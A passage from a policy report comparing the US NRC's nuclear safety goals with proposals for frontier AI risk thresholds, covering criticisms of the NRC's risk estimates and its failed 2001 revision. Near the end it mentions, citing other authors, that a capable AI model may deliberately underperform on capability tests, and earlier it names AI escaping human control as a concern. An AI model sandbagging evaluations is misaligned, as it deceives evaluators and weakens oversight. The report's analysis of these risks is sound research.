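A broader criticism is that the calculations cannot support the weight placed on them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, a critique by a US advocacy group, called the NRC's accident probabilities incomplete and inaccurate, and urged the agency to stop using them to reduce safety margins. The Union of Concerned Scientists gave three examples:

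- Risk studies assumed that ageing did no damage, although ageing materials had killed four workers.
- They assumed that reactor vessels could not fail, although embrittled metal had forced the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts to close.
- They assumed that workers made far fewer mistakes than operating experience showed.

Using mean estimates does not answer this kind of objection, because a mean reflects only the uncertainty in what analysts have modelled and leaves out accidents they never thought of. For example, early analysts largely missed pump seal failure at Surry.

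The NRC's advisory committee, the ACRS, accepted much of the criticism. In 1987 it wrote of a "fundamental inability" to calculate precise values of risk, and said the staff must leave enough margin in the regulations to allow for this. It still thought the staff and the industry would make more consistent decisions with the goals and PRA than without them. In 1985 it had also supported a principle that no single issue or accident should account for more than about 10 percent of an objective. For prompt death, that would be 5×10⁻⁸ per year, which leaves room for several problems, including undiscovered ones.

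In 1990 the Commission refused to turn the numerical objectives into licensing standards. That is a good answer to critics as long as the numbers are one consideration among several, but it weakens as the agency gives them more influence over what a plant may do.

### The revision that failed in 2001

By the late 1990s the policy statement no longer matched the agency's practice. It omitted the CDF and LERF guidelines the staff were using, and it still contained the abandoned large release guideline. Callan (1998), in *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement*, asked the Commission to consider changes.

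The ACRS suggested adding an upper limit to each goal, an idea from its 1980 proposal. If a plant's risk was above the limit, the NRC would act immediately. Between the limit and the goal, it would look for improvements that were worth their cost, and below the goal it would do nothing. Travers replied that the backfit rule already worked roughly this way, with adequate protection as the upper limit. But adequate protection has no number, and the staff wanted more experience with risk-based regulation before trying to set one.

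Few people outside the agency wanted a revision. At a thinly attended workshop in November 1999, a representative of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, doubted that PRAs were valid and feared that the NRC would use new goals to relax its rules. Industry representatives objected that making CDF a goal in its own right would create a new and much more conservative standard.

In June 2000 the Commission approved most of the staff's plan. It also told the staff to write into the statement that the safety goals are "goals" and not limits (Vietti-Cook, 2000, *Staff Requirements*). In January 2001 Travers submitted the new text, which added the CDF and LERF guidelines and dropped the one on large releases. In March the Nuclear Energy Institute complained to the NRC chairman about "major new additions" in the draft.

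The Commission rejected the text in April by four votes to one. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2001) contains each member's reasons. Chairman Richard Meserve thought that small changes would distract the agency from its larger effort to base its regulations on risk. Commissioner Diaz thought that other NRC documents already covered everything in the draft, and worried that it would cause instability. Commissioner Merrifield thought that the benefits did not justify the staff time. Commissioner Dicus, who voted in favour, called the draft "modest, reasonable, and timely".

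The majority wanted the staff to return with a more significant revision once the larger effort had progressed, but the Commission has not adopted one since.

### Contaminated land

Most of the harm from the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan came from the evacuation and the contamination of land, which the QHOs do not cover.

Regulators had long known about the gap. In 1985 the NRC's steering group on the safety goals wanted cost-benefit analysis to include economic losses outside the plant. But it recommended leaving the loss of things like farmland, parks and burial grounds out of the goals, except for their economic value, because the loss was so hard to quantify. In 1997 the staff cited Chernobyl as evidence that land contamination can be a major consequence of an accident.

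Travers's 2000 paper explains that after a large release, much of the population's dose comes from contaminated ground and food rather than from breathing in the passing cloud. NUREG-1150 assumed that the authorities would move people away if they faced more than 2 rem in the first year or 0.5 rem in any later year. A stricter rule would reduce the dose and therefore the number of cancers, but more people would lose their homes. A plant can therefore do well on the cancer objective partly because the analyst assumes that people nearby will be moved away.

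The staff nevertheless recommended against a goal for land contamination, because the models were weak at predicting contamination far from a plant. They proposed a sentence stating that there should be no adverse impact on the environment. The Commission rejected this wording in favour of saying it would consider the need to minimise such impacts, but this softer sentence was dropped with the rest of the revision in 2001.

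After Fukushima, Borchardt (2012) offered the Commission three options in *Consideration of Economic Consequences within the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Framework*. The Commission could keep its existing approach, update its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, or explore larger changes, which might include a policy on property damage modelled on the safety goals. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) favoured exploring larger changes, but three of its members preferred updating the guidance because that would keep regulation stable.

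The industry favoured keeping the existing approach. In *Consideration of Economic Consequences within the NRC's Regulatory Framework*, a presentation for the Nuclear Energy Institute, Andersen (2012) argued that this was not the same as doing nothing. At the same briefing, the NRC heard that its staff were already updating the dollar value of radiation exposure, the cost of replacement power and the computer model for economic losses.

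In March 2013 the Commission chose to update the guidance and said that economic consequences should not have the same regulatory standing as adequate protection of health and safety. The staff began by reviewing the agency's existing cost-benefit rules and practices, and sent the Commission the review, *Regulatory Gap Analysis of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cost-Benefit Regulations* (Satorius, 2014). The NRC now assigns a dollar value to land when it weighs a proposed safety improvement, but it has no stated limit on how often a plant may make land uninhabitable.

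### Goals in other countries

Some other regulators have dealt with these objections directly. Canada has targets for core damage, for small releases that would require a temporary evacuation, and for large releases that would require people to move away for a long time. After Fukushima, Japan set a target for releases of caesium-137, which can keep land contaminated for decades. A release of more than 100 terabecquerels should happen no more than once in a million reactor-years.

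Britain uses two levels for each risk, much as the ACRS suggested, and one of its targets covers accidents that would kill 100 or more people. For a plant in the middle of a city, that target would be much harder to meet than the QHOs.

### Where things stand in late 2026

The NRC had not changed the 1986 statement by 2025, when it completed its history of the goals, but the statement's role has grown. In 2000 the Commission insisted that the goals were not limits. In 2020 it told its staff that its policy on the goals provides "an acceptable minimum safety standard for new reactors", which is close to treating them as limits.

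The question came up again in Part 53, a set of licensing rules written mainly for advanced reactors. The NRC's October 2024 proposal asked developers to put forward a comprehensive measure of a plant's risk and a matching objective. They could choose the QHOs, but the proposal did not make them a fixed legal requirement. It drew 915 comments, and the NRC published its replies in March 2026 (NRC, 2026).

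A separate 2026 proposal would drop the principle that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable", which governs how far operators must reduce doses below the legal limits. Dropping it would not change the QHOs.

The proposed rule of July 2026 follows Executive Order 14300, which President Donald Trump signed in May 2025. The order told the NRC to revise all its regulations and to focus its safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". The agency estimates that the proposed rule would save it and the industry $1.86 billion. Its list of major provisions does not include any change to the safety goals or the QHOs, but several of the provisions would give risk estimates more influence:

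- A plant's owner could use calculated risk to show that a modification raises the chance of an accident or malfunction only minimally. Under the existing rule, that is one of the tests for making a change without the NRC's prior approval.
- Owners and developers could propose criteria based on risk in place of the detailed requirements in the regulations.
- Draft guidance would use numerical thresholds to decide which events a plant's design must cope with and which fall outside it.

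The proposal would also loosen emergency planning rules, although the estimated number of deaths in an accident depends heavily on how quickly people can evacuate.

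## What do proposals for AI risk thresholds take from the NRC?

Some proposals for AI risk thresholds borrow the NRC's practice of using its goals to judge general requirements. Others cite its core damage figure, or only the precedent of a regulator setting a number. None of the main proposals adopts the NRC's 0.1 percent ratio, though people who compare tolerable risks across engineering fields sometimes cite it as an example of how cautious other fields are. The proposals cover frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The main concern is that such a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, or could escape human control.

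At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which they would treat an unmitigated risk as intolerable. They could use estimates of risk, but most have used capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which a developer commits to added safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that these thresholds use capability as a proxy for risk and do not state the likelihood and severity of harm.

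### Using a risk limit to set other thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) made an early case for borrowing from the NRC. A risk threshold might state that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. In most industries, companies compare the risk of each decision directly with such a limit. The paper cites the NRC as an exception, because the agency uses its safety goals to judge the need for "new generic requirements on nuclear power plant licensees".

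The proposals recommend that AI developers do something similar. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then map how a model's abilities could lead to harm. From this map it would estimate the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring the risk back down. That level becomes the capability threshold, and in day-to-day decisions the company tests its models against it instead of estimating the risk again. The NRC's surrogates work in much the same way, since engineers calculate core damage frequency (CDF) and seldom calculate deaths.

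Koessler and colleagues take some details from the 1983 version of the goals, including a 50-mile radius for what they call the societal threshold. The Commission cut the radius to 10 miles in 1986.

They also want any increase in risk stated in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. This helps explain why nobody has borrowed the NRC's ratio, which is relative and so allows more added risk where the existing risk is higher. For AI systems escaping human control, there is no existing death rate to take 0.1 percent of. Cyberattacks do have a baseline, but it is unclear whether it should include harm from existing AI systems. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that if developers compare each new model with those already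 available, the total risk could grow exponentially.

Koessler and colleagues give five arguments for risk thresholds:

- They concern harm to society directly, whereas a capability threshold may restrict a harmless ability.
- They allow the same unit, such as expected deaths, for cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a company can spend its safety budget consistently.
- They tie risk estimates to decisions, which makes the estimates harder to ignore.
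- A company that sets its limit in advance cannot so easily decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.
- They leave developers free to choose their safeguards, so regulators do not lock in immature ones.

The main argument against AI risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. There is little data from past incidents, and researchers have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers.

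A second objection is that general-purpose models have too many uses for a developer to foresee or be responsible for. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can specify which effects count, much as courts do when they decide who is liable for an injury. Third, a company that must stay below a limit has a reason to estimate its risk as low. Regulators could check the estimates, or require the company to split a scenario into steps and have separate assessors judge each one. Finally, people will disagree about how much risk is acceptable, but companies already make that choice implicitly whenever they release a model.

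The unreliability of the estimates is harder to resolve, so the paper recommends using risk thresholds to inform decisions and help set capability thresholds, but not to determine either until the estimates improve. The Commission took a similar position on its own goals in 1986.

### Borrowed structures and numbers

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) borrow the NRC's layering of objectives. They expect early safety cases for AI to rely on broad objectives or capability thresholds, and later ones to measure risk directly and add objectives for specific risks. They cite the 1986 policy statement for this last step.

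They also give an example of a numerical limit: an AI system's chance of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people must stay below 10⁻⁷ per year. This isn't an NRC number, because the quantitative health objectives (QHOs) do not limit the deaths in a single accident. Koessler and colleagues report that regulators in other industries accept a 1,000-death accident at frequencies from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ per year, so the example is near the lenient end of that range.

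The International Center for Future Generations, a European think tank, includes the core damage figure in a comparison of industries. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan write that the NRC requires operators to demonstrate a core damage frequency below 10⁻⁴ and a large release frequency below 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year. This overstates how binding the figures are, since the first is only a benchmark and the Commission abandoned the second.

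Behrens and Özcan draw a lesson from the NRC about who defines acceptable risk, but they do not propose either of its numbers for AI. In the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, governments commonly define acceptable risk and companies must show that they meet the definition. AI companies mostly do both themselves. When Behrens and Özcan compared the companies' safety frameworks in October 2024, those with thresholds used qualitative ones, such as OpenAI's scale from "low" to "critical".

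Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, treat nuclear energy as one precedent among several, alongside aviation, healthcare and chemical manufacturing. They are interested in its methods, including probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), and do not offer definitive estimates of likelihood. They also ask whether to compare a limit with the mean estimate or with the upper end of the range, a question the Commission faced in 1986. They leave that choice open but want wide margins. For a model whose weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) will be public, they suggest a threshold halfway to a human expert's ability, because the developer cannot withdraw the model later.

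*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes nuclear energy as the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, but it takes nothing from the safety goals. It draws instead on nuclear safety cases and on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the industry's liability for accidents.

### Who should name the number?

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer want AI companies to follow the general precedent of stating acceptable risk as a number. Their paper is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI. They reviewed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, dated December 2023 to March 2025, and found that none gave the level of risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards. They ask each company to publish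 that level, along with an estimate of the total risk and an explanation of how it reached both.

The proposals take no figure from the NRC. Their example of good practice is NASA, which they describe as frequently publishing its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the thresholds at which it would halt. They mention nuclear power only as a mature industry whose operators understand their machines well enough to survive several unexpected failures at once.

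Collman and colleagues also want the estimate to include dangers nobody has thought of. They accept that this figure would be a guess, but argue that even a rough one is useful, because a 20 percent chance of disaster calls for different decisions from a 0.2 percent chance. Their proposal goes further than the NRC, which uses engineering judgement and layers of protection to allow for what its calculations omit.

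In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West object to companies choosing the risk threshold at all. They work at the AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the AI industry. They rely on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per person per year, with a design target at least a thousand times lower. His upper limit is 200 times the NRC's objective for prompt death.

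Khlaaf and Myers West care more about Starr's view of who should decide whether a risk is acceptable. He thought that in a democracy, technical experts should quantify the risk and society's representatives should make that judgement. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have taken it over and used an arms race with China to justify weaker standards. The NRC's goals partly fit Starr's model, since appointed commissioners rather than reactor manufacturers chose the 0.1 percent figure.

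The nuclear standards may be weakening. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) assesses efforts to lower long-established safety thresholds so that companies can build nuclear plants faster, and links these efforts to the demands of AI.

### Numbers in laws and company frameworks

The laws and company frameworks that these papers examine do not state an acceptable probability of catastrophe. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares three companies' approaches to cyber thresholds. OpenAI's "High" level includes models that can automate attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". Google DeepMind's threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no cyber threshold. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly criticizes "meaningful uplift", a phrase developers use for help with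 biological weapons, as too vague to enforce consistently.

Some frameworks set numerical limits on test scores rather than on risk itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a company that set cut-offs on an internal test and on MASK, a public test of whether a model lies under pressure. The company did not explain why those scores were a good indicator of the risk its models posed.

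California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set numerical thresholds for the severity of a catastrophic risk but not for its probability. Both define it as a risk that could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. According to Anterola and colleagues, California can penalise developers for failing to follow their own frameworks, but not for missing a common standard. The EU's AI Act calls for measures proportionate to the severity and probability of a risk, but its numerical threshold, 10²⁵ operations, applies to the computation used in training.

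Anterola and colleagues try to estimate how much harm AI adds through cyberattacks. They multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would happen without AI. Suppose that without AI, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, succeed in 10 percent of them and do $1 million of damage each time, or $100 million in total. An AI model that raises their success rate to 15 percent would add $50 million of damage a year.

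The real inputs are much less certain. The paper starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. By its calculation, the developer of a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that public access would add roughly $67 billion of harm a year. The paper describes many of its inputs as illustrative assumptions, and the $1 billion benchmark comes from SB 53, where it refers to a single incident rather than a yearly total.

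The lowest threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose does not depend on these figures. The NRC similarly set its core damage benchmark before the calculation that now supports it. The proposed threshold requires stronger safeguards once a model can complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network at a rate distinguishable from zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten, so models had already crossed the threshold when it was proposed. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to support any number.

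### An illustration: the prompt-death objective applied to everyone

The following calculation is an illustration that none of these authors proposes. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill everyone on Earth. Each person's annual risk of dying in it would then equal the annual probability of the catastrophe. The NRC's limit for prompt death, 5×10⁻⁷ per year, would allow a probability of 1 in 2 million per year, or about 1 in 20,000 over a century.

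If AI exposed all 8 billion people to the risk that the NRC's objective allows for a nuclear plant's average neighbour, 5×10⁻⁷ a year, the expected toll would be 4,000 deaths a year. For a plant with 5,000 people living within a mile, the same limit allows one expected death every 400 years. Commissioner Bernthal raised the same objection on a smaller scale, using the example of a plant in Central Park.

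A limit on expected total deaths would be far stricter. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a 10⁻⁷ chance per year of killing 1,000 people, which comes to 0.0001 expected deaths a year. For a catastrophe that kills 8 billion people, the same expected toll would require a probability of about 1 in 80 trillion per year, 40 million times lower than the limit for a plant's neighbour. Neither calculation counts the future generations who would never be born.

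The risk to each person also depends on the number of AI developers. The NRC's objectives apply to each plant, and few people live within a mile of more than one, but everyone would be exposed to a catastrophe caused by any AI developer. If ten developers each just met the limit of 1 in 2 million per year, the combined risk would be about 1 in 200,000 per year.

### Capability thresholds compared with nuclear surrogates

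A capability threshold, like core damage frequency, is easier to assess than deaths. An analyst can convert core damage frequency into a risk of death because it is a frequency, but a capability threshold shows only whether a model has a given capability. To turn that into a risk, someone must estimate how many people would try to misuse the model, how often they would succeed and how much harm they would do.

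Koessler and colleagues observe that companies setting these thresholds have mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely it is to do so. This approach is closer to the list of "credible" accidents US regulators used before probabilistic risk assessment than to core damage frequency.

The harm a given capability could cause also depends on circumstances such as the skill of attackers and the strength of society's defences. A model that is acceptable when only vetted customers can use it might be unacceptable if anyone can download it. The NRC staff had a similar problem in 1989, when their definition of a large release depended on who lived near the plant. An AI developer, however, controls who gets access unless someone steals the model. Test results also vary, because models do better on the simulated network attack when they can use more computation. Anterola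 and colleagues therefore specify a fixed amount of computation for the test.

Reactor analysts also had an agreed way to model failure, and many of the parts in their models, such as pumps and valves, had a track record. Researchers have adapted fault trees and PRA to AI, but Raman and colleagues are not yet confident enough in any single method to recommend it on its own. Unlike a reactor, a highly capable AI model may also deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities, as Collman and colleagues point out.

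A reactor also has one purpose and a known site. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that nobody can assess the safety of a general-purpose model in the abstract. They compare this to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design, not vehicles in general. On this view, a risk threshold makes sense for a specific use of AI, such as choosing military targets, but not for a model that people may use for almost anything.

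The Commission left sabotage out of its safety goals because it considered the risk unmeasurable, so the goals offer no precedent for quantifying deliberate misuse, which is central to the AI thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Misuse is easier to quantify for cybercrime, where surveys of victims provide some data, than for biological weapons.

Supporters of risk thresholds can reply that risk estimates for nuclear plants were also uncertain when the NRC published its goals, and could span a factor of ten or more for a single plant. The NRC at first used the goals to judge regulations, not individual plants, so an error about one plant mattered less than it would have in a licensing decision. Koessler and colleagues' proposal has a similar advantage, because a company would use uncertain risk estimates to set its capability thresholds and would not need a new estimate for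 every release.

The reply is a good argument for trying to set AI risk thresholds, but a weaker one for relying on them. By 1986 the NRC had more than a decade of experience with PRA, and its experts broadly agreed on what could damage a reactor even when they disagreed about how often it would happen. Experts on AI disagree about whether some of the worst outcomes are possible at all. The distinction between general rules and individual cases also offers less protection in AI, because the NRC was judging rules for dozens of reactors, whereas only a handful of companies develop frontier models. An error in a general threshold could affect every one of them.
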